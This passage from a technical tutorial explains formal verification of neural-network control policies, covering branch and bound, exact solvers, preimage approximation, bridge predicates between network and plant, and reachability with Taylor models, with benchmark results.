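When the bounds neither prove a rule nor reveal a violation, most tools use branch and bound. They split the problem into two smaller ones, compute new bounds for each and drop every piece for which the bounds prove the rule. Once no pieces are left, they have proved the rule for the whole problem.

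Bounds are tighter on smaller boxes, and the simplest way to split an input box is to cut it in half along one input. How much this helps depends heavily on which input is cut. Suppose the lower bound on a score difference is 3x₁ + 0.1x₂ plus a constant, on a box 1 wide in x₁ and 10 wide in x₂. Cutting the longest side would split x₂. Li and colleagues usually prefer to multiply the size of each coefficient by the width of its side and split the input with the largest product. The products here are 3 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so this rule splits x₁.

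Input splitting suits policies with few inputs. Halving every side of a five-dimensional box twice gives 1,024 boxes, and halving three times gives 32,768. α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. But with eight inputs, two rounds give 65,536 boxes, and for a camera image even one round is infeasible. Tools avoid much of this growth by splitting only the boxes that remain undecided.

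The alternative is to split on a neuron, as exact star sets do, with one branch where its input z is at least 0 and another where it is at most 0. In the robot example, splitting on h₁ has the same effect as cutting the region at x = 0. In a deeper network, the part of the box where z ≥ 0 can have a complicated shape, so the bounds have to take the condition into account. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to a method that does this by adding the condition to the bound with an adjustable weight.

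Neuron splitting is more practical when there are many inputs, because the number of pieces depends on how many neurons cross zero. It is also guaranteed to finish, because once every ReLU has a fixed state, the network is linear on that piece and a linear program can check the rule exactly. Repeatedly halving the inputs may never finish if the winning margin shrinks to zero somewhere in the region.

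A typical α,β-CROWN run starts with a quick search for a violation, using the network's gradients to move test inputs towards one. If this fails, the tool computes bounds once for the whole region, then splits it into smaller boxes and keeps looking for violations in them. Kaulen and colleagues report that a 2025 addition, which discards the settled part of a box before splitting the rest, can cut running time by more than half on some control problems. If time runs out before every box is settled, the result is inconclusive, and the proof has to treat the action as possible.

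### Exact solvers

Another approach is to give the network and the counterexample to a general solver as one set of constraints. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver combines logical case analysis with arithmetic, so it can represent h = ReLU(z) as "if z ≥ 0 then h = z, else h = 0".

A mixed-integer solver handles linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. If z lies between L < 0 and U > 0, the ReLU becomes

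h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ z − L(1 − b), h ≤ Ub, with b equal to 0 or 1.

When b = 1 these constraints force h = z, and when b = 0 they force h = 0. Katz and colleagues used a version with one very large constant in place of the bounds L and U. Tight bounds help because the solver first lets b take any value between 0 and 1. This gives exactly the triangle that the approximate star set uses, and the triangle shrinks as L and U move closer together. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can therefore compute L and U with its own bounding method and pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver.

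General solvers did poorly on ACAS Xu in 2017. Katz and colleagues tested five of them on eight simple problems that each had a solution, with a four-hour limit for each problem. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, two others solved two each, and the mixed-integer solver Gurobi solved three.

Reluplex solved all eight, each in 93 seconds or less. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, by temporarily letting a neuron's output differ from the value its input implies. The solver repairs these mismatches one at a time, and splits on a neuron only after repairing it five times. Often, only about a tenth of the neurons needed splitting.

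α,β-CROWN now settles every ACAS Xu property in the annual competition, and on the policy benchmarks in the survey by Marzari and colleagues, bound-based tools scale better than exact solvers as the number of rules grows.

### Why some problems stay hard

The proof that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete comes from Katz and colleagues, who turn a logic puzzle into a network. Take the clause "p or q or not r", where each variable is 0 for false or 1 for true. The expression

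1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − r))

equals 1 if at least one of the three parts is true, and 0 otherwise. A network can compute one such expression per clause and add up the results. With n clauses, the sum reaches n only if some choice of variables makes every clause true. A few extra neurons keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A fast method for every network would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly, and with it every other problem in the class NP.

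This makes the problem NP-hard. It is also in NP, because running the network once is enough to check a proposed violation. No similarly short check is known for the absence of violations, and a branch-and-bound proof may consist of a very long list of pieces.

These results concern the worst case. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and so up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of ReLU states, but Reluplex needed only about 1.5 million splits in total for the 41 proofs in the first row of the table. An engineer can reasonably try to verify a policy with thousands of neurons, but a timeout is not evidence of a violation.

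Counting the inputs that violate a property is harder than deciding whether any exist. The survey describes counting as #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a Boolean formula. An exact count also answers the yes-or-no question, since it shows whether the number is zero. For continuous inputs, counting becomes computing the region of violating states and measuring its volume. This requires finding every violation, whereas a yes-or-no check can stop at the first.

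### Finding the states that lead to a forbidden action

We can't tell from a single violation whether the policy fails in one tiny corner of the region or across half of it. To find out, we compute the preimage of the forbidden action, which is the set of all states in X where the policy chooses that action.

Suppose the robot must never turn left when x is in [−1, 0.2]. Left beats right when x > 0 and also beats forward there, so the exact preimage is [0, 0.2], counting the tie at 0. A tool can approximate it with linear relaxation. Using the bounds from the previous section with α = 1, we get

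(11x − 1)/3 ≤ left − right ≤ (7x + 1)/3.

The lower bound is positive when x > 1/11, so left certainly outscores right on (0.091, 0.2]. The upper bound is negative when x < −1/7, so left certainly loses on [−1, −0.143). The comparison with forward changes neither result. These bounds give an under-approximation, (0.091, 0.2], which contains only violations, and an over-approximation, [−0.143, 0.2], which contains all of them. Splitting at x = 0 makes both exact, except for the tie.

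*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to larger networks. It represents the preimage as a set of polytopes, which are regions with flat sides. It tunes the relaxations to bring the polytopes' total volume closer to that of the true preimage, and keeps splitting regions until it reaches a target coverage. For an under-approximation, coverage is the share of the true preimage that the polytopes fill. PREMAP estimates the true volume from random samples, so the coverage is approximate, but every state in these polytopes provably leads to the action.

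Sampling methods do not provide this last guarantee. ε-ProVe divides the region with a single decision tree. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) presents RF-ProVe, which uses many shallow trees trained on 20,000 labelled states. Each tree proposes boxes in which every sampled state led to the action. RF-ProVe keeps a box only if it contains enough such states, and samples more states when necessary. If less than a fraction R of the box leads to the action, the chance that n independent samples all do is below Rⁿ. With R = 0.995, 1,379 samples bring this chance below 0.001.

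That risk is for one box, and it adds up over many. Keeping the total risk below 0.001 across 32,000 candidate boxes would take about 3,450 samples per box, only 2.5 times as many as for a single box.

The survey by Marzari and colleagues compares these methods on four tasks, and the RF-ProVe paper also reports the number of polytopes or boxes. VCAS is a collision avoidance system that advises aircraft to climb or descend. Cartpole balances a pole on a cart, and Lunarlander lands a spacecraft. In Dubin's rejoin, an aircraft joins another in formation. According to *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023), the Cartpole and Lunarlander policies have two layers of 64 neurons. The Dubin's rejoin policy has two layers of 256 and picks one of four rudder settings and one of four throttle settings at the same time.

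| Task | Method | Coverage | Error | Pieces | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 100% | 0% | 131 | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 15 | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 90.48% | 0.02% | 122 | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 15 | 0.3 s |
| Cartpole | PREMAP | 75.5% | 0% | 66 | 32.4 s |
| Cartpole | ε-ProVe | 76.47% | 0.27% | 72 | 2 s |
| Cartpole | RF-ProVe | 76.8% | 0.3% | 22 | 4.5 s |
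| Lunarlander | PREMAP | 75.1% | 0% | 97 | 85.4 s |
| Lunarlander | ε-ProVe | 76.51% | 0.5% | 440 | 12.2 s |
| Lunarlander | RF-ProVe | 75.63% | 0.3% | 42 | 59 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 1,002 | 656 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | ε-ProVe | 85.02% | 0.3% | 4,929 | 260 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.08% | 0.3% | 136 | 66 s |

The exact method appears only for VCAS because it can't handle the larger policies. Coverage is near 75 percent on Cartpole and Lunarlander because the methods stopped at that target. The target for the other two tasks was 90 percent. On Dubin's rejoin, only RF-ProVe reached it, and ε-ProVe ran out of memory. PREMAP may have reached a limit on the number of splits, since Zhang and colleagues used a limit of 1,000 in their own tests.

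The error column gives the share of the returned volume where the action does not win. RF-ProVe's second round of sampling keeps this error low. Without that round, it rose to about 3.5 percent on Lunarlander and Dubin's rejoin.

For a forbidden action, though, these errors matter less than the missing coverage. An error of 0.3 percent means that a small part of the region marked as dangerous is harmless, but coverage of 90 percent leaves a tenth of the dangerous states outside that region. States outside it therefore can't be assumed safe, even when the polytopes are provably correct, as PREMAP's are. If we instead compute the states where the policy obeys the rule, errors matter more because they mark dangerous states as safe, while missing coverage only makes the result more cautious.

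A safety proof can also use an over-approximation of the forbidden action's preimage, because the policy never chooses that action outside it. An over-approximation can take less time to compute than an under-approximation. On Dubin's rejoin, Zhang and colleagues needed 590 seconds for an under-approximation that covered 75 percent of the preimage, and 42 seconds for an over-approximation about 24 percent larger than the preimage.

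## Joining the action set to a model of the controlled system

Once we have an enclosure of the policy's actions, we can check those actions against the plant. For a guarantee with no time limit, we need to show that no single step leads out of an inductive invariant. Zhou and Tripakis replace the single formula for this, which covers the network's step (Next_NNC) and the plant's step (Next_ENV) together, with two conditions:

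(IndInv ∧ Next_NNC) ⟹ Bridge
(Bridge ∧ Next_ENV) ⟹ IndInv′.

The bridge predicate, Bridge, is a condition on the state and the action. The first formula requires Bridge to hold for every state in the invariant and the action the network takes there. A network verifier can check this formula because it does not include the plant. The second formula requires the plant's next state to lie in the invariant whenever Bridge holds. It leaves out the network, so an SMT solver can check it.

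The method is sound. For any state in the invariant, the first formula implies that the bridge holds for the network's action in that state. The second formula then implies that any next state the plant allows is also in the invariant, as the original formula requires.

It is also complete, meaning that a suitable bridge exists whenever the original formula holds. One such bridge is "the state is in the invariant and the action is the network's action", which makes the first condition trivially true and the second the same as the original formula. This bridge is useless in practice because the SMT solver still has to reason about the whole network. A useful bridge must be much simpler than the network and still rule out enough of the actions that the network never takes.

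### Why the bridge has to mention the state

The simplest approach is to give the plant model only the action set, but Zhou and Tripakis show that this can fail even when the set is exact. Their example is a counter whose state s is a whole number that starts at 0 and should cycle through 0, 1, 2 and 3. The plant resets s to 0 if the action a is at least 0, and adds 1 to s if a is negative. The network outputs −1 when s is 0, 1 or 2, and 1 when s is 3, so s stays between 0 and 3.

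The exact action set over this range is {−1, 1}. A bridge that only requires a to be 1 or −1 allows s = 3 with a = −1, which leads to s′ = 4. This counterexample is spurious, because the network outputs 1 at s = 3. A better network verifier can't remove it, because the action set is already exact. Adding the condition 0 ≤ s ≤ 3 doesn't help either, because s = 3 satisfies it.

The bridge has to record which action goes with which state:

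(0 ≤ s ≤ 2 and a = −1) or (s = 3 and a = 1).

The first part leads to 1, 2 or 3 and the second leads to 0, so the proof succeeds.

### A list of cells

Zhou and Tripakis build such bridges automatically. They divide the invariant into cells p₁, …, pₙ and use a network verifier to compute a set ψᵢ that contains every action the policy can take in pᵢ. The bridge holds if, for some i, the state lies in pᵢ and the action lies in ψᵢ. The first condition is then true by construction. The second breaks up into n smaller checks, which can run in parallel:

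(pᵢ ∧ ψᵢ ∧ Next_ENV) ⟹ IndInv′.

The algorithm starts with the whole invariant as the only cell on its list and repeats these steps:

1. Take a cell from the list and compute an enclosure of the policy's actions in it.
2. Ask the SMT solver whether every state in the cell, combined with every action in the enclosure, leads to a next state in the invariant. If so, add the cell and its action set to the bridge.
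3. Otherwise, ask whether every one of these combinations leads out of the invariant. If so, stop, because the candidate is not inductive.
4. If neither holds, split the cell and put the pieces on the list.

When the list is empty, the proof is complete.

Step 3 checks every combination because a single violation could be spurious. If every combination leads out of the candidate invariant, the policy's real action does too, so the violation is real. This shows only that the candidate is not inductive. The closed loop may never reach the cell in question, and another invariant may still prove the system safe.

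### Finishing the two-neuron loop

In the two-neuron loop, x′ = x + 0.5u and the candidate invariant is [−1, 1]. With the whole interval as one cell, interval arithmetic gives u ∈ [−1, 1]. This bounds the next state only to [−1.5, 1.5], so the check fails. The worst case is the spurious pair x = 1 and u = 1. Other pairs, such as x = 0 and u = 0, stay inside the candidate invariant, so the algorithm splits the cell at 0.

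On [−1, 0] the actions lie in [0, 1], which gives x′ ∈ [−1, 0.5]. On [0, 1] they lie in [−1, 0], which gives x′ ∈ [−0.5, 1]. Both ranges lie inside [−1, 1], so the cart never leaves that interval.

This proof has no margin, because the second cell still allows x = 1 with u = 0. If wind could also push the cart by up to 0.1 per step, the proof would fail with two cells. It would succeed with four cells of width 0.5, which keep x′ within [−0.75, 0.75] before the wind acts.

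The zonotope needs only one cell. It describes the action as u = −x + e₂/4 − e₃/4, so

x′ = x + 0.5u = x/2 + e₂/8 − e₃/8,

which lies in [−0.75, 0.75], although the action range was looser than the interval result. The table gives the result for each enclosure. The real policy gives x′ = x/2, so the exact range is [−0.5, 0.5].

| Enclosure | Cells | Range of u | Range of x′ | Stays in [−1, 1]? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
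| Intervals | 1 | [−1, 1] | [−1.5, 1.5] | not proved |
| Intervals | 2 | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] | proved |
| Zonotope | 1 | [−1.5, 1.5] | [−0.75, 0.75] | proved |
| Linear relaxation, α = 0 | 1 | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] | proved |
| Linear relaxation, α = 1 | 1 | [−2, 2] | [−0.5, 0.5] | proved |
| Approximate star | 1 | [−1, 1] | [−0.5, 0.5] | proved |

Linear relaxation with α = 1 has the widest action range in the table, yet its range for the next state is exact. At x = 1 it allows actions from −2 to −1. The extra actions push the cart back towards the centre, so they do no harm. The tightest action bounds are therefore not always the best for the safety proof.

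### When splitting never ends

The algorithm may run forever, even on a candidate that is inductive. Suppose the policy is u = ReLU(1 − x), which drives the cart towards x = 1. The next state is then (x + 1)/2, which never exceeds 1. But in the last cell, [1 − w, 1], the actions range over [0, w], and combining x = 1 with u = w gives x′ = 1 + w/2. The check fails for every positive w, so the algorithm keeps splitting the last cell. Completeness guarantees that a bridge exists, but not that it consists of finitely many boxes. A zonotope would preserve the relation u = 1 − x exactly, and here that relation proves the invariant in one cell.

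The algorithm can also fail to report real violations when the plant is partly random. Suppose a strong gust of wind could push the cart out of the invariant from some states, but a weaker gust would leave it inside. For any cell that contains such a state, step 2 fails because the cart might leave, and step 3 fails because it might stay. The algorithm then keeps splitting cells forever, although simulating one step from such a state with the strong gust would reveal the violation.

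### The maze experiments

In Zhou and Tripakis's maze, the network reads the object's position (x, y) and outputs two numbers a and b, and the plant is

x′ = x + 0.1a, y′ = y + 0.1b.

The object starts with x between 0.3 and 0.4 and y between 0.6 and 0.7. The network was trained to bring it to a goal with both coordinates between 0.8 and 0.9. The proof covers only staying in a safe region, with x between 0.22 and 0.98 and y between 0.54 and 0.98, and not reaching the goal. The candidate invariant is a slightly smaller box, with x between 0.25 and 0.95 and y between 0.55 and 0.95.

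In a second version, the plant multiplies each movement by an unknown factor between 0.5 and 1. Zhou and Tripakis trained nine networks for each version, with two layers of 32 to 1,024 neurons. They bounded the actions with auto_LiRPA. The table shows some of the results.

| Neurons per layer | Fixed movement: undivided check | Fixed movement: split proof | Cells split | Varying movement: undivided check | Varying movement: split proof | Cells split |
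|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 52 s | 0.7 s | 12 | 40 s | 0.8 s | 14 |
| 48 | 410 s | 0.5 s | 10 | 3,002 s | 0.4 s | 8 |
| 56 | 1,204 s | 0.4 s | 8 | over 1 hour | 0.5 s | 9 |
| 128 | over 1 hour | 2.2 s (not inductive) | 64 | over 1 hour | 1.4 s | 28 |
| 512 | over 1 hour | 3.0 s | 60 | over 1 hour | 2.3 s | 45 |
| 1,024 | over 1 hour | 1.9 s | 38 | over 1 hour | 5.2 s | 102 |

The undivided check timed out on every network with more than 56 neurons per layer. In the split proof, each split halves a cell along both coordinates, dividing it into four smaller cells. For the largest network with fixed movement, the algorithm examined 153 cells, split 38 of them and proved the other 115, which form the bridge. The number of splits depends on the size of the network, how the policy behaves near the edge of the invariant, and how tight the bounds are.

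The candidate failed for the network with 128 neurons per layer and fixed movement. That network may still be safe, because the safe region extends a little beyond the box.

The comparison favours the split proof because the undivided check used a general-purpose solver. Zhou and Tripakis also ran NNV, which handled 50 steps of the fixed-movement maze with the largest network in a few seconds. But that result covers only those 50 steps, and both NNV and another tool, JuliaReach, failed on some other cases because their enclosures were too loose.

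### Giving the whole loop to a network verifier

The network verifiers that Zhou and Tripakis tried could not express the maze's equation of motion, but α,β-CROWN now can. Li and colleagues give an example that adds 0.1 times a network's output to its input, as the maze does. They treat a disturbance as an extra input with its own bounds. The verifier can then bound the next state directly. In the two-neuron loop, it could choose α to minimize the range of x′ rather than the range of u, which would give α = 1.

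Joint analysis also works for invariants that aren't boxes. A Lyapunov function V is zero at a target state, positive elsewhere, and falls at every step. If V falls throughout the part of a box where it is below some level ρ, and no step from there leaves the box, then that part is an invariant. Li and colleagues turn this into a condition that a verifier can check at every point x of the box: either V(x) is at least ρ, or the next state lies in the box and V has fallen by a required fraction. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) also gives α,β-CROWN the entire loop as one graph. The verifier then splits the box until it has proved the condition on every piece, splitting more finely near the target, where V barely changes and the bounds have to be tighter.

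For a smooth plant with known equations, joint analysis may therefore be the better choice today. Splitting the proof is still useful when the plant model is a logical formula, a program or a set of differential equations that a network verifier doesn't support.

### Where the invariant comes from

Zhou and Tripakis's algorithm checks a candidate invariant that the user has to supply. They leave finding invariants automatically to future work. In the maze, a box slightly smaller than the safe region was enough, but a fast car needs an invariant that relates speed to distance, because a gap that is safe at low speed may be too short at high speed.

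*Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (Ye, Zhang and Xu, 2026) automates a related search. The neural network is part of the plant model, where it corrects a simpler set of equations, and no fixed policy determines the actions. They approximate the largest set of states from which some choice of actions keeps the system within its limits forever, and represent it as a union of boxes. A fixed policy may not choose those actions, so the set may not be invariant under that policy. But every safe invariant of a fixed policy lies inside this largest set, so states outside an outer approximation of it can be left out of a candidate invariant.

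Another source is existing control theory. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) starts from a control envelope, a rule that specifies the permitted actions in each state. In the paper's cruise-control example, the envelope always permits full braking, but permits other accelerations only under conditions on the distance and relative speed. A proof in the proof assistant KeYmaera X shows that every controller obeying the envelope avoids a collision for unlimited time. The proof includes an invariant and covers the continuous motion between decisions.

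Teuber and colleagues then derive the condition that, in every state of the invariant, the network's action must be one the envelope permits. This condition often contains products of variables, which ordinary network verifiers don't support. Their tool encloses these products in piecewise linear bounds, runs a standard verifier, and checks each apparent violation exactly to discard the spurious ones.

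They applied this to networks that advise pilots to climb or descend, each with six layers of 45 neurons. They assumed that the intruder flies level and left out "clear of conflict" advisories. When the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend", the tool proved the networks safe in about 20 minutes each. The other six cases were unsafe, with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of violations. In one of them, the network switched its advisory from a climb to a descent, which led to a near mid-air collision six seconds later. The proof for "do not climb" needed the exact check because the linear pieces alone produced spurious violations.

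### Deriving the network's condition from the plant

Zhou and Tripakis start from the network's behavior and check whether the plant stays safe under it. Teuber and colleagues work in the opposite direction, deriving a condition on the network from the plant. Their approach is an example of assume-guarantee reasoning, an older method for verifying large systems. One proof shows that a component is safe if the rest of the system meets some assumption, and a second shows that the assumption holds. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposed using this method for autonomous systems that contain deep networks.

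The weakest assumption rules out only behaviour that would make the system unsafe. For the two-neuron loop, we can calculate the weakest condition that keeps the cart in [−1, 1]. The next state x + 0.5u must lie between −1 and 1, so

−2 − 2x ≤ u ≤ 2 − 2x.

At x = 0 any action from −2 to 2 is acceptable, and at x = 1 any action from −4 to 0. A policy keeps [−1, 1] invariant exactly when it meets this condition, as u = −x easily does. A condition on the action alone would have to work for every x in [−1, 1] at once. Since x = 1 requires u ≤ 0 and x = −1 requires u ≥ 0, it would allow only u = 0 and reject every policy that ever moves the cart.

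Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, automatically compute weakest assumptions for a system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. A conventional controller uses these estimates to choose whether to go straight, turn left or turn right. The assumptions therefore concern the network's estimates rather than control actions.

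One method models the controller and the aircraft as a finite set of states and lets the network return any estimate. An algorithm finds the runs that end in an error, such as leaving the taxiway, and works backwards to the estimates that made the error unavoidable. The resulting assumption about the network forbids those estimates and allows all others.

In the coarsest model, distance and heading have three ranges each, which gives nine possible estimates. When the aircraft is on the right of the taxiway and pointing right, it must turn left. Three of the nine estimates make the controller turn left, so the network is allowed to return any of them, including two that are wrong. Requiring an accurate estimate would be stricter than necessary for safety.

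The assumptions are also much smaller than the models they come from. The coarsest model has 99 states and its assumption has 7. With 101 distance ranges, the model has 92,709 states, and the algorithm produces an assumption with 301 states in 82 seconds. These assumptions refer only to the estimates, because the aircraft doesn't know its true position while taxiing. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that such an assumption is never more permissive than one that also refers to the true state, and in some systems it allows no behaviour. This is the same loss as in the counter and the cart.

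They could not complete the second half of the proof because the network is large and its images depend on light and weather that nobody can model exactly. Instead, they propose using the assumption to test the network or monitor its output.

### Contracts in a proof assistant

A contract between network and plant can be a single inequality. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, consider a car on a straight road in a crosswind. The network reads the car's current and previous measured positions, p and q, and outputs a change in sideways velocity, u. The contract applies when both readings are within 3.25 of the centre, and requires

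|u + 2p − q| < 1.25.

The ideal correction, u = −p − (p − q), counters both the car's distance from the centre and its drift since the last reading. Under the contract, the network's output must differ from this value by less than 1.25. A proof by induction shows that every controller satisfying the contract keeps the car on the road forever, provided that the wind changes by at most 1 per time step and the sensor is off by at most 0.25. The inequality covers the whole region, so the plant's half of the proof needs no list of cells.

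Daggitt and colleagues wrote this proof in four proof assistants. Their language, Vehicle, translates one statement of the contract into both a query for a network verifier and a definition for the proof assistant. This removes the risk that the network verification and the proof use slightly different contracts. Teuber and colleagues had joined the two by hand.

The proof assistant still does not check the network's half of the proof. In the Rocq version, for example, the network's contract appears as an axiom. If the network verifier wrongly certifies a false contract because of an error like those SoundnessBench exposed in 2025, Rocq will accept the contract and everything that follows from it. Daggitt and colleagues suggest importing checkable proofs from the network verifier, which would close this gap.

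### Programs that call a network

In a real vehicle, the network is usually one function call inside a larger program. Ordinary program analysis can track the possible values of each variable, but it has no useful description of what the call returns. It can stay sound by assuming the network might return anything, but then it can rarely prove that the vehicle won't crash.

*Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues) connects program analysis with network analysis. When the program analysis reaches a call to the network, it passes the set of possible inputs to the network analysis, which returns a set of possible outputs. The program analysis continues with that set and may reach the call again with new inputs, since each action changes the vehicle's next position. The sets exchanged at each call form the bridge, so nobody has to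 write it down in advance.

Christakis and colleagues tested their combined analysis on 26 variants of Racetrack, in which a vehicle crosses a grid without hitting obstacles. The program has about 400 lines of C, and its network has 14 inputs and chooses one of nine accelerations. Some variants randomly replace the chosen acceleration with zero, so the number of possible runs grows exponentially over the 50 steps. On one map with this noise, the combined analysis proved for most starting positions that the vehicle reaches the goal without a crash. When they let the network return any value, even their most precise program analysis could not prove that the vehicle avoids a crash.

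The proof can also fail because of how the program analysis stores the action set. Suppose the network can return only action 1 or action 7. An analysis that stores each variable as a single interval records this as [1, 7], which adds the five actions in between. In Racetrack, extra actions like these made the proof fail even though the network analysis had found the right set. Christakis and colleagues therefore used a program analysis that can store several intervals per variable.

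## Proofs over many steps and for several components

Checking one step is enough for a guarantee without a time limit, but only if an inductive invariant is already known. Without one, a tool can follow the closed loop forward from its starting states, computing an action set and then a set of next states at every step. If none of the state sets intersects the unsafe region, the system is safe for the number of steps computed.

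### How errors compound

In the two-neuron loop, the cart starts in [−1, 1] and halves its distance from 0 at every step, so after ten steps it is within 0.001 of the centre. Interval arithmetic instead gives a range of [−57.7, 57.7] after ten steps, because it ignores the link between state and action. If the states fill an interval of width w, the computed actions also fill an interval of width w. The plant adds half the action to the state, so the next computed interval has width 1.5w.

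The zonotope does better because it records that the action is close to −x. Even if the tool starts each step from a fresh interval, the range shrinks to three quarters of its width each time and is [−0.056, 0.056] after ten steps.

Errors can also grow when the action bounds are exact. Suppose the plant rotates the state by 5 degrees per step, roughly as the position and velocity of a swinging weight rotate when plotted against each other. If the states fill an upright square, the next states fill a tilted one, and the smallest upright box around it is 8 percent wider. After 72 steps, the true square is back where it started, but the computed box is about 320 times as wide. Shorter steps make this worse because the tool draws a new box more often. With 1-degree steps, the box is about 480 times as wide after a full turn. This growth is called the wrapping effect, and it also occurs between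 the layers of a network.

The two kinds of error feed each other, because a wider set of states also loosens the action bounds.

### Taylor models

To avoid wrapping, a tool can describe the current state as a function of the starting state. A Taylor model does this with a polynomial plus an interval that contains the polynomial's error. For the rotating plant, the polynomial is linear and exact, so the computed set does not grow over 72 steps. In general, wrapping can still affect the error interval, but not the polynomial.

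Most plants in this field follow differential equations, and the tool Flow* builds Taylor models for them over short stretches of time. Take a plant with ẋ = −x that starts at some x₀ in [−1, 1] and runs for 0.1 seconds. Its solution satisfies

x(t) = x₀ − ∫₀ᵗ x(s) ds.

Inserting the crude guess x = x₀ on the right gives x₀(1 − t), and inserting that gives x₀(1 − t + t²/2). To bound the remaining error, the tool picks a trial interval, say ±0.0002, adds it to the polynomial and inserts the sum once more. The result differs from the polynomial by at most 0.1³/6 + 0.1 × 0.0002, or about 0.00019. This is less than 0.0002, which proves that the true solution also stays within 0.0002 of the polynomial. If the bound had exceeded 0.0002, the tool would have tried a larger interval.

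The network needs a similar description. *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) uses Verisig, which turns the network into a dynamical system. This works for smooth activation functions such as tanh, which solves the differential equation y′ = 1 − y², and it lets Flow* analyse the network and plant together. Sherlock instead approximates the network by a polynomial over the current set of states and bounds the largest difference between the two. POLAR passes a Taylor model through the network layer by layer. In each case the action remains a function of the state, so the analysis can use the fact that a cart at x = 1 receives a push to the left.

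Keyi Shen and Glen Chou built a faster version of this idea, called DiffReach, which they describe in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*. In its simplest form, each of its Taylor models is

c + Az + I,

where z contains the variables that describe the starting set and the time, c is a vector, A is a matrix and I is an error interval for each state variable. An optional extra term captures some curvature. The fixed format suits graphics processors, which can handle many sets at once. It also makes the size of the reachable set differentiable, so gradient methods can reduce it.

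At each decision, DiffReach runs CROWN on the network with the Taylor model of the state as input, and requires the lower and upper bounds to have the same slope. The bounds then amount to a linear function plus an interval, so the action is a Taylor model in the same variables as the state. DiffReach then treats the action as an extra state variable that stays constant until the next decision.

Shen and Chou write that earlier combinations of Flow* and CROWN typically reduced the state to intervals before analysing the network, which discards the relations between variables. Sasaki and colleagues instead describe one such tool, CROWN-Reach, as combining its Taylor models and linear bounds symbolically.

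The largest test of DiffReach used a swarm of six quadrotors with 72 state variables in total. DiffReach bounded the swarm's states over 100 steps of 0.02 seconds each in about 0.2 seconds of computing time. Its position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulated runs. Simulations can only underestimate the true ranges, so the computed ranges are on average at most 1.37 times as wide as the true ones.

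The bounds were looser in other cases. For a robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables, the computed range of the arm's tip was almost twice the simulated range in one direction. For a single quadrotor with a neural controller, the computed volume was 1.9 times the simulated volume at the original horizon and 18.6 times at five times that horizon. These are medians over the runs with finite bounds; at long horizons, the bounds became infinite in 42 percent of runs. Shen and Chou list long horizons and plants with sudden contact, such as a robot hand touching an object, as open problems.

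### Unrolling several steps

Another remedy is to avoid computing intermediate sets. The tool writes several steps as one computation graph that repeats the network, followed by the plant's equations, for each step. It then bounds the last state directly in terms of the first. For the rotating plant, 72 unrolled steps form a single linear function, and its bounds are exact.

*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) notes that unrolling gives tighter sets than analysing one step at a time but takes more computation. CROWN's worst-case computation grows with the square of the number of layers, so unrolling 100 steps can take up to 10,000 times as much computation as analysing one step, while analysing 100 steps separately takes only 100 times as much. A compromise is to unroll a few steps, compute a box, and start again from that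 box.

Shen and Chou compared DiffReach with unrolled CROWN over ten steps of a randomly initialised network that represented the plant. Unrolling gave slightly tighter sets, but DiffReach was about 100 times faster.

### Splitting the starting set

A tool can also divide the starting states into pieces and follow each piece separately, in parallel if needed. The system is safe if it is safe from every piece. In one of Shen and Chou's tests, using eight pieces reduced the volume of the computed set from 92 to 28 and raised the running time from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds.

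Splitting reduces the initial errors but not the rate at which they grow. With interval arithmetic, the width of every piece in the two-neuron loop still grows by half at each step. Halving the width of the pieces therefore allows only 1.7 more steps before the bounds are as wide as they would have been without it, since 1.5^1.7 is about 2. Splitting works best with a method that already keeps the growth rate low, or when only a few variables cause most of the error. For the quadrotor at the longest horizon, Shen and Chou split only the three angles that describe its orientation. Using eight pieces lowered the volume ratio from 18.6 to 6.2 and the share of runs with infinite bounds from 42 to 24 percent.

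### Results from the annual comparison

The 2026 comparison of closed-loop tools used the same 12 benchmarks as the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025). The table shows some results for CORA, which represents sets of states as polynomial zonotopes. These can describe curved sets because their coefficients can be multiplied together.

| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers | Decisions | Simulated time | Result | Computing time |
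|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified car reaches a goal | 4 | 1 of 500 | 50 | 10 s | proved | 8 s |
| Rotating body avoids an unsafe set | 6 | 3 of 64 | 30 | 3 s | proved | 5 s |
| Quadrotor reaches and holds a height | 12 | 3 of 64 | 50 | 5 s | proved | 33 s |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 2 of 64 | 30 | 6 s | proved | 412 s |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 2 of 64 | 30 | 6 s | proved | 2.3 s |
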